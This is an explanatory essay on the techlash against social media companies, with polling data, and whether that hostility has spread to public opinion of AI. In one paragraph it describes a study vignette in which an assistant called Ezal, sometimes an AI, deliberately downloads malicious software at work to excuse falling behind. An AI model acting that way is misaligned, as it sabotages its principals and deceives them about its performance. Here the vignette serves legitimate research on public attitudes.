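# The techlash and artificial intelligence: whether anger at social media has carried over to AI, and what it has done to policy

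## What was the techlash?

The techlash began around 2016, when the public, the press and politicians started to turn against social media platforms and large technology companies. Before then, most Americans thought well of firms such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, and politicians of both parties were happy to appear with their founders. A series of scandals followed over election interference, personal data and the welfare of teenagers, and by 2021 trust in the industry had dropped on all the main surveys that tracked it. Artificial intelligence (AI), which some of the same companies build, reached a mass public soon afterwards, when the chatbot ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Commentators often attribute AI's unpopularity to the techlash. Whether they are right depends partly on what the techlash was, how deep it went and who felt it.

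### The word

Most accounts trace the word "techlash" to The Economist, where the columnist Adrian Wooldridge published "The coming tech-lash" in November 2013. He predicted that the tech elite would "join bankers and oilmen in public demonology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2020). In a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2019) reported finding an earlier use, from Advertising Age in 2000, where the word meant a dislike or distrust of everything digital. That is closer to a general attitude than to a political event, so it seems fair enough to credit Wooldridge with the modern sense.

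But Wooldridge did not quite foresee what came. Tennant (2014), in *Expect a Public Backlash Against the Uber-Rich Tech Elite*, summed up the forecast at the time as one about the excesses of the newly rich, whereas much of the backlash that followed was about what news feeds do to the people who read them.

The word "techlash" caught on in 2018. The Economist published "The techlash against Amazon, Facebook and Google" that January, according to Wiktionary's *techlash*, and Naughton (2018), in *The ‘techlash’ goes mainstream*, asked why the magazine had taken so long. Oxford Dictionaries shortlisted the word for 2018 Word of the Year, defining it as a "strong and widespread negative reaction" to the growing power of large technology companies. More than 600 news articles used it in 2019, according to RealClearPolicy's *COVID-19 Killed the 'Techlash'* (2020).

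People disagree about when the techlash itself began. A speaker at Stanford quoted in Columbia Journalism Review dated it to the 2016 US elections. Particle's *the story of techlash and how the future might be different* starts its list of key moments in February 2017, when the engineer Susan Fowler described sexual harassment at Uber. *some old notes on the techlash* points to books from as early as 2012 that accused Facebook and Google of taking on the functions of a state. The criticism clearly predates 2016, but it had a much smaller audience before then.

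### Platforms and Section 230

Much of the anger was directed at platforms, which are services such as Facebook or TikTok that host and rank what their users post. The company's software determines who sees which posts and in what order, largely by predicting what will hold each person's attention, because holding attention lets the company sell more advertising. Critics can therefore object to what the company leaves up, what it takes down, or what its ranking promotes.

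Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, gives online services in the United States unusual freedom by shielding them from most liability for what their users post. Two earlier court rulings had made it legally riskier for a service to moderate posts than to leave them alone. In 1991 a federal judge decided that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried, since it had not reviewed the contents. In 1995 a New York court decided that its rival Prodigy was liable for a user's post because Prodigy did moderate its message boards.

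Congress removed the risk with two rules. Courts may not treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts, so someone defamed by a Facebook post can sue its author but generally not Facebook. A service is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material it finds objectionable. These protections do not cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims, and they have never covered words that the company itself writes.

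### From the 2016 election to the Facebook whistleblower

Days after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "pretty crazy" to think that fake news on Facebook had influenced the result, a remark he later said he regretted. Over the following year, the public learned that staff at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, had run accounts in which they posed as Americans and posted about race, guns, immigration and the candidates. Facebook told Congress in autumn 2017 that about 126 million people might have seen the material.

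There is little evidence that the Russian operation changed votes. In 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues compared survey respondents' answers with what had appeared in their Twitter feeds and found no measurable link between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. But the companies had either failed to notice a foreign operation on their own services or failed to disclose it, which was damaging regardless of the effect on the vote. The British writer Jamie Bartlett was already using the word "techlash" while Robert Mueller, the special counsel, was drawing Facebook into the Russia investigation. Bartlett welcomed the backlash as a check on the industry but worried that it was turning into blind rage.

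In March 2018 newspapers in London and New York reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had worked for the Trump campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their agreement. An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had built a personality quiz that ran on Facebook, and about 270,000 people installed it. Facebook's rules at the time also let an app collect data on the installers' friends, so the quiz gathered data on as many as 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. Zuckerberg testified before Congress that April, and in 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, fined Facebook $5 billion. Many researchers doubt that Cambridge Analytica's psychological profiles were much use for persuading anyone. The lasting grievance was that people had lost control of their data, without consenting, because of something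 a friend clicked on.

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on internal Facebook documents. Their source was Frances Haugen, a former product manager, who went public in October and told a Senate subcommittee that the company put profit ahead of safety. According to the best-known document, a slide from the company's own research, Instagram (which Facebook owns) made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure applied only to girls who already reported such issues. The correction was fair but did little to help the company. Critics who had mostly been arguing from outside Facebook could now cite its staff.

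By the time Haugen's documents came out, the dispute over whether social media harms teenagers' mental health was already several years old. Among American high-school girls, the share reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, according to the federal government's youth survey. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt blame smartphones and social media, mainly because the rise began just as most teenagers got both. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that the use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Haidt and Twenge answered that such averages lump boys with girls and television with Instagram, and that the association is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. Researchers have not settled the question, but in a survey by Ipsos (2023),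 80% of Americans were concerned that digital technology was driving mental health problems among the young.

### How far trust fell

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, regularly asks Americans whether various institutions have a positive or negative effect on the way things are going in the country. Technology companies received very positive ratings in 2015. Pew's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact* shows that these ratings fell over the next four years, by similar amounts among Republicans and Democrats. Pew published later results in *Anti-corporate sentiment in U.S. is now widespread in both parties* (2022) and *From Businesses and Banks to Colleges and Churches* (2024), which appears to be the most recent.

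| Reading | Positive | Negative | Mixed, neither or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| July 2019 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| October 2022 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| January 2024 | 53% | 44% | 3% |

The four rows almost certainly mix two polling methods, so the negative column doesn't show a single trend from 17% up to 47% and then slightly down. In 2019 nearly a fifth of respondents volunteered a mixed verdict or gave no opinion, which is typical of telephone interviews. In 2022 and 2024 Pew used an online panel, where almost everyone picks a side, so some of the apparent jump in negative views after 2019 is probably due to undecided people having to choose. The online figures also start higher, with 58% of each party positive in 2019, compared with 54% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans in that July's poll. Positive views fell by 21 points between 2015 and 2019 in the earlier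 polls, and from about 58% to 49% between 2019 and 2022 in the online ones, with a partial recovery since.

The public relations firm Edelman, which surveys trust every year, found a drop of about the same size over a longer period. US trust in the technology sector fell from 78% in 2012 to 57% in 2021, and global trust fell from 77% to 68%, according to Brookings' *Techlash continues to batter technology sector*. Even after the drop, Edelman found that technology was still the most trusted industry overall.

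Part of this fall in trust reflects a loss of trust in institutions of every kind, but technology companies lost more than the others. The best evidence is the American Institutional Confidence Poll, which asked about many institutions at once and returned to some of the same people. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 5,400 Americans in summer 2018 and 4,070 in 2021, including 2,370 from the first round. Brookings' *How Americans’ confidence in technology firms has dropped* reports that average confidence fell for every institution on the list. It fell furthest for Facebook, Amazon and Google, which each lost between 13% and 18% of their 2018 score. Confidence in the three companies dropped in every age, race, gender, education and party group, and the youngest fifth of respondents lost it faster than any other age group.

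Gallup's yearly question about confidence in institutions has included large technology companies only since 2020, so it misses the first years of the techlash. The share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in them was 32% in 2020. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) puts it at 29% in 2021, 26% in 2022 and 2023, 27% in 2024, 24% in 2025 and 20% in 2026. The drop between 2020 and 2022 looks like general distrust, because confidence in nearly every institution fell; for the public schools it went from 41% to 28%. But of the 16 institutions with readings in both 2022 and 2026, only the medical system and large technology companies fell by more than three points. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026) puts the share with very little or no confidence in large technology companies at 41%, up from 32% a year earlier, and no other institution had a comparable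 increase.

Pew's newest figure is similar, although the question is about people rather than companies. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% of Americans had confidence in technology company leaders to act in the public's best interests in November 2026, lower than for any other group Pew asked about. Only 4% had a great deal of confidence, according to *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026). Figures from 2023 on are harder to use as a measure of the techlash because "large technology companies" increasingly means companies that sell AI, so a low score may partly reflect opinions of AI. The figures up to 2022 are better evidence of anger at social media.

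### Two kinds of anger

Republicans and Democrats both soured on the industry, but largely over different things and at different times.

Conservatives complained of censorship. In mid-2018, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Technology Companies*, 85% of Republicans thought it likely that social media sites intentionally censored political views the sites objected to, and 64% thought the major companies favoured liberals over conservatives. These beliefs became more common after Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021. *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (Anderson, 2024) reports the two figures as 93% and 71%.

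On the left, people complained about corporate power and about content the companies failed to take down. Several candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination wanted to break up the biggest firms, and critics faulted Facebook for declining to fact-check political advertisements. Ipsos found Democrats somewhat more likely than Republicans to worry about large businesses having too much power (83% against 74%) and about radicalisation through social media (86% against 78%). The parties differed more over censorship, which 66% of Republicans but only 25% of Democrats called very likely in Anderson's 2024 data.

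Both complaints led politicians to attack Section 230. Joe Biden said in January 2020 that the provision should be revoked because it protected a company that knowingly spread falsehoods. Four months later Trump signed an executive order to narrow it because he believed it protected companies that silenced conservatives. Biden wanted companies to remove more content and Trump wanted them to remove less, so their shared opposition to Section 230 did not amount to agreement on a bill.

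Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that social media harmed the country (71% against 59%), but less likely to want more regulation of major technology companies. In 2018, 57% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans told Pew that the government should regulate these companies more, and in 2024 Anderson found 60% and 45%. Hostility may therefore be an unreliable predictor of policy.

The timing also differed. In Pew's online surveys, positive views among Republicans fell from 58% in 2019 to 38% in 2021, while Democrats stayed near 58%. Republicans then recovered to 49% by January 2024. In the Institutional Confidence Poll, Republicans' confidence in the three companies also fell over 50% more than Democrats' did. The main decline among Democrats seems to have come later. Gallup recorded a double-digit fall in their confidence in large technology companies in 2025, the year several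 technology executives attended Trump's inauguration. By June 2026, only 13% of Democrats had confidence in these companies, against 29% of Republicans. Some of the decline among Democrats is the party out of power losing confidence in institutions generally, which Gallup finds for most of the institutions it tracks.

Concern about children was the exception to this. Ipsos found that 82% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats were concerned about young people's mental health, unusually close agreement for American polling on technology.

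### Did the public share it?

Sceptics argued at the time that the techlash was mostly confined to newsrooms and Washington. Birchler (2019), in *The Phantom Tech Backlash*, shared a New York Times opinion piece titled "There Is No Tech Backlash", which noted that complaining about technology had become fashionable. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, pointed out in *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* that even after the fall to 50%, technology companies ranked second among the institutions in Pew's 2019 poll, just behind churches.

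Polling gives considerable support to the idea that the public did not turn against technology companies as sharply as the press did. In a Pew survey that began about ten weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke in 2018, 74% of Americans said the major technology companies had done more good than bad in their own lives, and 63% said the same about society. On ethics, 69% thought these companies were no better or worse than others. Support for more regulation should have risen if the public had followed the press, but it was 51% in both 2018 and 2024, and varied between 44% and 56% in the years between.

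People also kept using the products. About seven in ten American adults used Facebook in both 2016 and 2021, and its monthly users worldwide grew from under 2 billion to nearly 3 billion. But use is weak evidence of approval when everyone else is on the service too. In an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American college students on average wanted payment to give up TikTok or Instagram alone, but would have paid to have everyone at their college, themselves included, leave together. Bartlett had a less charitable explanation for why people kept using platforms they resented, which was that they were behaving like a "self-hating addict". The Institutional Confidence Poll complicates that explanation, because confidence held up better among regular users of social media than among people who stayed away from it.

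The sceptics are most clearly right that the public did not condemn the industry as a block. Brady and Rivers (2022), in *Public Perceptions of Technology Companies and Possible Government Actions*, asked 2,048 adults about 12 companies. More than 40% had a positive impression of Amazon and of Google, and 15% or fewer had a negative one. Facebook (24% positive, 31% negative) and Twitter (12% and 26%) were the only companies that more people viewed negatively than positively, and they rated below Pfizer, Walmart and Coke. Facebook was also the only company that more people wanted to break up than to leave alone, by 41% to 29%. The figures for Google were 32% and 39%.

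People still liked what Google and Amazon sold, but they had begun to have doubts about the companies. In the Institutional Confidence Poll, Google was the fourth most trusted institution in 2018 and Amazon the second, but by 2021 both had slipped to around the middle. Brady and Rivers found that more people distrusted Google with personal data than trusted it.

Americans still view the internet more favourably than social media. *Technology and Its Effects* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 72% call the internet's effect on their own lives positive and 8% negative, compared with 35% and 30% for social media. They judge social media's effect on the country far more harshly. Anderson found that 64% think it is mostly negative and 10% mostly positive, figures that had hardly changed since 2020. The strongest version of the sceptics' claim, that the press invented the techlash, is therefore wrong.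 Public opinion certainly changed, although Pew's comparison of 2015 with 2019 cannot show whether it changed before press coverage did.

Public opinion shifted, but the issue was low in what pollsters call salience, which is how much people care about an issue compared with others, regardless of which side they take. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans in July 2026 to name the country's most important problem, almost nobody mentioned the advance of computers or technology, and the share never rose above 1% in the other recent polls Gallup lists. The question is a demanding test of salience, because most people name only one problem, usually the economy or the government.

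## How could anger at social media carry over to AI?

Carry-over is the part of people's hostility to AI caused by earlier experience with social media and technology companies. Someone who dislikes both Facebook and ChatGPT may be an example, or may dislike each for separate reasons.

Anger at social media could carry over to AI in several ways. People may judge AI by the companies that make it. If they find AI too hard to assess, they may rely on how much they trust the tech industry. They may also expect AI to turn out the way social media did. Finally, campaigners and lawmakers may move on from social media to AI, which could change the law even if public opinion didn't change. All four could be true at once, but they have different implications for who is likely to be hostile to AI and what would change their minds.

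### The same companies

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also makes AI systems, and so does Google, which owns YouTube. A parent who blames Instagram for a daughter's unhappiness might therefore think badly of Meta's chatbot without having used it. Furze argues in *AI and the Techlash* that "AI is Big Tech", and ties even OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to the older industry because its chief executive, Sam Altman, used to run Y Combinator, which invested in many social media platforms.

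A failure in one product often hurts a company's other products. A scenario experiment in China, *Spillover effects of food recalls*, found that a recall of unsafe milk made people less willing to buy the brand's other products. The more they worried about their health, the less willing they were.

If people judge AI in this way, they should trust Meta's AI less than AI from a newcomer such as Anthropic, which has never run a social network. They should also trust Google's AI more than Meta's, because Brady and Rivers found that Americans thought much better of Google than of Facebook. The effect should appear only among people who know which company makes which product. Probably few ChatGPT users have heard of Y Combinator, so Altman's old job there is unlikely to have hurt ChatGPT's reputation much.

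Newcomers may not escape so easily, though, since a scandal at one company sometimes damages its competitors. Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, tested when this happens in three experiments. The usual explanation is that a scandal spreads only if it brings the competitor to mind and seems informative about it. According to Arway (2019), in *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects*, a scandal spread in these experiments when the brand at fault was typical of its category. Participants prompted to think about how Nike and Reebok differ thought Reebok less likely to be involved in a scandal like Nike's.

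Facebook is a very typical social media company, so its scandals should have hurt Twitter too. They should hurt a chatbot company only if people see it as another technology company rather than as something new.

Later studies also found that similarity matters. *When do unethical brand perceptions spill over to competitors?* (Trump and Newman, 2016) found that one brand's unethical conduct made people think less of its competitors' ethics only if the competitors were similar. The damage was more likely to spread when people thought about the details of the wrongdoing rather than the bigger picture. If that holds for technology, a vague sense that the industry is greedy may do AI less harm than a clear memory of how a personality quiz collected data on quiz takers' friends.

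*Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media* (Borah and Tellis, 2016) tracked online comments about 48 car models from four brands during a series of recalls. Complaints about one model increased complaints about others. The effect was strongest between brands from the same country, and dominant brands affected lesser ones more than the reverse. Facebook was a dominant American company and most of the AI newcomers are also American, so if the same pattern held, anger at Facebook would have been likely to spread to them.

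But all these brands compete for the same customers, and people don't choose between Instagram and a chatbot as they choose between Nike and Reebok. A competitor can also gain from a scandal. In 2017 many customers deleted Uber's app because they thought the company had undermined a taxi strike against President Trump's immigration order. Arway describes how they switched to Lyft, which had come out against the order. An AI company could likewise present itself as the responsible alternative, but at some risk. Roehm and Tybout concluded that a competitor's denial "will boomerang" if the scandal has not yet spread to that competitor, presumably because the denial makes people suspect a connection they hadn't considered.

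Once people think badly of one AI system, they seem quick to think badly of others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants, in which people who learned of a failure by one government AI system expected more failures from a different one. Participants generalised less from one person's failure to another person. The researchers think this is because AI systems all look alike to people.

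In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) found something similar for misconduct. Participants read about an assistant called Ezal who deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. When Ezal was an AI, they judged AIs in general more harshly, but when Ezal was human, their view of humans in general didn't change. In an earlier experiment, which compared chatbot assistants with human personal assistants, misconduct worsened opinions of both groups about equally. The double standard may therefore depend on how broad the group is.

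Both teams measured how one AI affects opinions of another, and two AIs have more in common than Facebook and an AI do. Still, their results make it harder to test whether people judge an AI by the company that made it. If people lump AI systems together, distrust of Meta could lower trust in every company's AI. People would then trust Meta's AI only a little less than a newcomer's, even though Meta's past had caused the distrust of both.

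### Trust as a shortcut

Most people can't check for themselves whether an AI system is safe, so they have to rely on the judgement of others. Eiser and White, in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, illustrate this with a weather forecast. The less certain people are about whether it will rain, the more they turn to someone who they believe knows more than they do and is motivated to tell them the truth. The techlash probably did little to weaken the belief that technology companies are knowledgeable, but it considerably weakened the belief that they are honest.

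Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, tested whether trust matters more when people know less. They asked 91 people to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities that manage it. Trust was strongly correlated with judgements of risk and benefit for hazards that participants knew little about, but the correlation was not significant for hazards they knew well.

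If people form their opinions of AI like this, distrust of technology companies should be linked to hostility to AI mainly among people who know little about AI, and the link should weaken as people become familiar with AI. That could take a while, because someone who uses a chatbot to write emails learns a lot about chatbots but very little about the long-term risks of AI.

People who use trust as a shortcut and distrust the industry would probably doubt AI's benefits as well as fear its risks, even for uses that sound plainly good, such as diagnosing disease. Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that people who saw a large risk in something tended to see little benefit in it, and that this tendency was weaker after controlling for trust.

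The study asked about the authorities managing a hazard, who aren't always the people who create it. For AI, they could be the companies, the government or both. Someone who distrusts OpenAI but expects regulators to control it has less reason to worry than someone who distrusts both. Distrust of government may therefore affect worry about AI as much as the techlash has.

### Learned expectation

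People may also have learned from social media what tends to happen when a company gives away something useful. Facebook promised to connect people with their friends, and by the time they read about its harms, many depended on it and found it hard to leave. Someone who remembers this may expect the same from a free chatbot, even if they understand AI and don't distrust the company that makes it.

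Laboratory research supports the idea that attitudes pass from familiar things to similar new ones. In 2004 Russell Fazio, Richard Eiser and Natalie Shook had participants play a computer game in which they learned which beans gained them points and which lost them points. The beans varied in shape and markings, and participants then judged unfamiliar beans by their resemblance to the ones they knew. Negative attitudes generalised more strongly than positive ones. If attitudes to technology work the same way, a bad experience with Instagram would lower people's opinion of AI more than years of satisfaction with Google Search would raise it.

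Furze sees this happening in education, where warnings that AI will damage pupils' thinking closely resemble earlier warnings about screens, "with the chatbot simply slotted into the role previously occupied by the smartphone".

If this account is right, the people most hostile to AI would be those who believe social media harmed them or their children, even if they use AI every day. They would worry more about what went wrong with social media, such as addiction and personal data, than about unemployment. They could readily accept that AI is useful, because Facebook was useful too, while people who rely on trust as a shortcut would find that harder to accept.

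The expectation may well be correct. If chatbots make money by holding people's attention, as social media platforms do, those platforms are a good guide to what chatbots will become.

However, people may make similar complaints about AI because AI companies do similar things, not because people have learned to expect harm. In *Rage Against the Artificial Intelligence?*, Oomen, Gonçalves and Mols (2024) studied public reactions to seven uses of AI, through news articles and more than 180,000 posts and comments on Facebook and Reddit. One case was Clearview AI, a facial recognition app built on billions of images from social media and other websites. They argue that people objected mostly to a lack of transparency, consent or influence, and less often to the technology itself. Facebook users had much the same complaint about Cambridge Analytica, but someone who had never heard of Cambridge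 Analytica would have had just as good a reason to object to Clearview.

### Organised politics

Laws can change even if public opinion doesn't. The fight against social media left behind campaign groups, legislative staff who knew the subject, and lawyers with theories they wanted to try in court. Taking on AI is much easier for these people than taking on Facebook was, because they can go back to the same donors and adapt bills about news feeds to cover chatbots.

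Furze describes how quickly campaigners can move to a new target. Jared Cooney Horvath, a cognitive scientist, wrote a book against screens in schools that became popular after he testified to the US Senate. Horvath told NBC News that the sentiment was already there and that "people needed the arguments". He also expected the campaign to spread, because parents who had pushed back against phones would realise they could do the same with school laptops. Furze thinks AI in education will be the next target. By Horvath's account, the campaign succeeded partly because of the public's mood and not through organisation alone, but that mood had evidently existed for some time before anyone organised around it.

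Organised groups may have unusual influence over technology policy because few voters give it much weight, so a lawmaker who follows the campaigners is unlikely to lose many votes. If the techlash reached AI through organised politics, the people behind AI bills and lawsuits should often be the same people who targeted social media, and the texts of those bills and lawsuits should resemble the earlier ones. Their timing should depend more on when a suitable case or a willing sponsor appears than on opinion polls. This would be an effect of the techlash on law rather than a carry-over of anger to AI, unless the campaigners also persuaded the public to dislike AI.

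### Why carry-over is hard to prove

Researchers have run surveys to see whether people who distrust technology companies also dislike AI, but even a strong link wouldn't show that one attitude caused the other.

General distrust is the obvious alternative explanation. Someone who distrusts banks, newspapers and Congress will probably distrust Facebook and AI as well, and might have disliked AI even if Facebook had done nothing wrong. Researchers can partly account for general distrust by comparing people who trust other institutions equally but differ in how much they trust technology companies. That may overcorrect, because what some people read on social media may have lowered their trust in institutions generally.

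Dislike of AI may also cause distrust of technology companies. A musician who hates AI-generated songs, for example, may lose trust in Google because it helps people make them. In a later review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist noted that most studies of trust use surveys, which give limited information about causality, and called for experiments on whether trust is a consequence of people's attitudes. The direction of cause is especially hard to determine from polls in the last few years, when many people already associated the companies with AI.

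The share of Americans who think social media is mostly bad for the country hardly moved between 2020 and 2024, so if hostility to AI grew over that period, anger at social media alone can't explain the growth. Furze observes that people online are much more hostile to AI in 2026 than when ChatGPT came out, and attributes this to wider discontent with the industry because the technology "hasn't fundamentally changed". But AI has changed a great deal since 2022, both in what it can do and in how many people use it, so other causes, such as fear for jobs, could easily account for the increase.

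Even if anger at social media stayed constant, it might explain which people became hostile to AI. It could also contribute to a rise in that hostility if something else changed, such as more people learning over time that Meta and Google make AI.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how large the carry-over could be. Suppose that 60% of people distrust technology companies, and that 60% of those people dislike AI, compared with 35% of everyone else. Suppose also that without the techlash, distrust would have stayed at 30%.

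| Invented figures, as a share of all people | Distrust at 60% | Distrust at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust the companies and dislike AI | 36% | 18% |
| Don't distrust the companies but dislike AI | 14% | 24.5% |
| All who dislike AI | 50% | 42.5% |

Carry-over is then at most 7.5 points, which is the 30-point rise in distrust multiplied by the 25-point gap between the two groups (0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075).

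Distrust of technology companies could account for 15 percentage points of the 50% of people who dislike AI. People who distrust the companies make up 36 of those 50 points, but 21 would remain if they disliked AI only as often as everyone else does. Half of the 15 points would have existed without the techlash, because 30% of people distrusted the companies anyway. A newspaper could truthfully report that 72% of AI's critics distrust the industry, but that figure would exaggerate the effect of distrust because it counts all 36 points.

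Even 7.5 points is right only if distrust of social media causes the whole gap between the groups. If general distrust accounted for 15 of the 25 points, carry-over would be 3 points (0.30 × 0.10), and if it accounted for all 25, carry-over would be zero. The calculation could also underestimate carry-over, because it counts only the effect of people's own distrust. If campaigners or angry friends turned trusting people against AI, some of the 35% would be carry-over too.

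### Evidence that would separate the routes

Panel surveys, which interview the same people repeatedly, can show which attitude came first. The American Institutional Confidence Poll interviewed some people twice before ChatGPT existed, so their opinions of ChatGPT can't have affected their answers. Researchers could now ask the same people about AI. If those who had lost the most confidence in Facebook were the most hostile to AI, that would be good evidence of carry-over, provided that losing confidence in other institutions didn't predict hostility just as well. Asking how much they know about AI and whether they have had bad experiences with social media would help to distinguish the use of trust as a shortcut from learned expectation.

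Experiments are better at establishing cause. For *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) asked 4,200 people about uses of AI in policing and varied, among other things, whether a local sheriff or the Federal Bureau of Investigation was using it. Researchers could do the same with companies by describing an identical chatbot as Meta's to some people and as a newcomer's to others. If the name changed people's answers, they would be judging AI by its maker. If it mattered less to those who had first read a clear account of how the chatbot performed in safety tests, people were probably using their trust in the company as a shortcut for judging its AI.

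To test learned expectation, researchers could remind some participants of what happened with social media, and others of a banking scandal, before asking both groups about AI. A difference between the groups would show that the comparison with social media can change people's views of AI, but not that people make the comparison unprompted. Finding no difference might mean that both groups were already thinking about social media.

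Comparing real companies avoids the artificiality of an experiment, but people might rate Meta's AI badly just because they think it's a worse product. It would help to ask respondents who makes each chatbot, since a grudge against Meta can't directly lower someone's opinion of a chatbot if they don't know Meta makes it.

Evidence of organised politics has to come largely from documents. Researchers could compare the wording of AI bills with earlier social media bills, and check whether the same sponsors, witnesses and law firms were involved in both. The most informative comparison would be between states where the public has similar views of AI but only some had an active campaign against social media. If the states with a campaign passed AI laws first, organisation probably mattered more than opinion.

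## How has public opinion of AI moved?

Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2021, and most of the increase came within about eight months of ChatGPT's release. Since then, the national figures have either stayed flat or fallen and risen again, depending on the pollster. Adults under 30 used to be the least worried age group but are now about as worried as the others. Existing anger at Facebook might help explain the jump in 2023, but it doesn't easily explain a dip, or why young people turned against AI so late.

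### The jump in 2023

Since November 2021, Pew Research Center has asked much the same question about how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. Respondents can choose more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The figures below come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The latest survey had 3,488 respondents.

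| Survey | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 50–64 | More concerned, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% | 56% |
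| June 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% | 59% |

The 2021 question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). This slightly different wording probably had little effect on the results, because Pew had switched to the present wording by December 2022 and still found only 38% of respondents more concerned than excited.

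Pew ran the December 2022 survey less than three weeks after ChatGPT came out, when many people had probably not heard of it. By the following summer the figure was 52%. Trust in the technology industry had already fallen far by 2021, so if anger at social media had been enough to turn people against AI, the first two surveys should have shown it. The anger might still have mattered once ChatGPT gave people a product to judge.

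Most adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023 had not used ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of adults had used it that year, so at least a third of all adults must have been concerned about AI without having used it. Their concern may have come from what they had heard about AI or from what they already thought of the industry, and the polling can't separate the two.

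The national share of people more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023, but only because age groups moved in opposite directions. It fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 and rose by 13 among those under 30.

### The dip in Gallup's figures

Gallup runs a yearly survey with Bentley University that asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% said more harm in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup interviewed 3,007 adults in May 2025 and 3,270 in May 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Chance is very unlikely to explain changes of eight or nine points in samples that large.

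The people who stopped thinking AI did more harm than good mostly came to think it did equal amounts of both. In 2025, 57% held that view, which left about 12% who thought AI did more good than harm. That share had fallen to 9% by 2026.

This path doesn't fit easily with the simplest version of carry-over, in which people still hold a fixed grudge from the 2010s. People are unlikely to have forgotten Cambridge Analytica between 2023 and 2025, and opinions of social media had barely changed by 2024. Confidence in large technology companies fell slightly while the share of people who thought AI harmful fell by nine points. Both measures worsened the following year, but a single year of moving together, after a period of moving apart, is weak support for a link.

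The dip means that anger at social media alone does not set the level of concern about AI. That anger could still account for a constant part of the concern while other factors raise and lower the total.

Opinions of business in general follow Gallup's AI figures more closely. Gallup (2025) found that 65% of Americans thought businesses had a positive effect on people's lives, up from 55% in 2022. The figure fell to 61% in 2026, when opinions of AI also worsened. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27%. People may be judging AI partly by how they feel about business at the time, whatever they think of Facebook. There are too few readings to be confident of this, because two short series can easily rise and fall together by chance.

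It's also unclear how well the dip reflects national opinion, since Pew's figure barely moved over the same years (52%, 51%, 50%, 52%). The two questions are about different things, and someone could think AI does as much good as harm but still feel uneasy about having more of it in daily life. Other evidence on the trend also conflicts. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that the share who said they were afraid of AI or called it dangerous fell from 16% in 2023 to 10%. *What does the public think about AI*, a literature review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found mixed evidence on how sentiment was changing.

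### Why young adults matter

The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Pew's figures for the same age group also dipped slightly in 2024 and then climbed steeply. The dip in Gallup's national figure therefore came from people over 30, as the 2025 report notes.

Most of the 20-point rise Gallup recorded among people aged 18 to 29 probably came from people changing their minds. New people joining the age group could explain some of it, but over two years they replace only about a sixth of the group. Even if every newcomer thought AI harmful and nobody who left had thought so, the share would have risen by only about 17 points. Sampling error aside, some young adults must have changed their minds.

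In each of Pew's surveys from 2021 to 2025, young adults were the age group least concerned about AI, or within a percentage point of it. This is evidence against the theory that people learned from social media what to expect of AI. Today's young adults spent their teens on Instagram and similar apps, and the young lost confidence in the big technology companies fastest during the techlash. If the theory were right, they should have been the first to be wary of AI.

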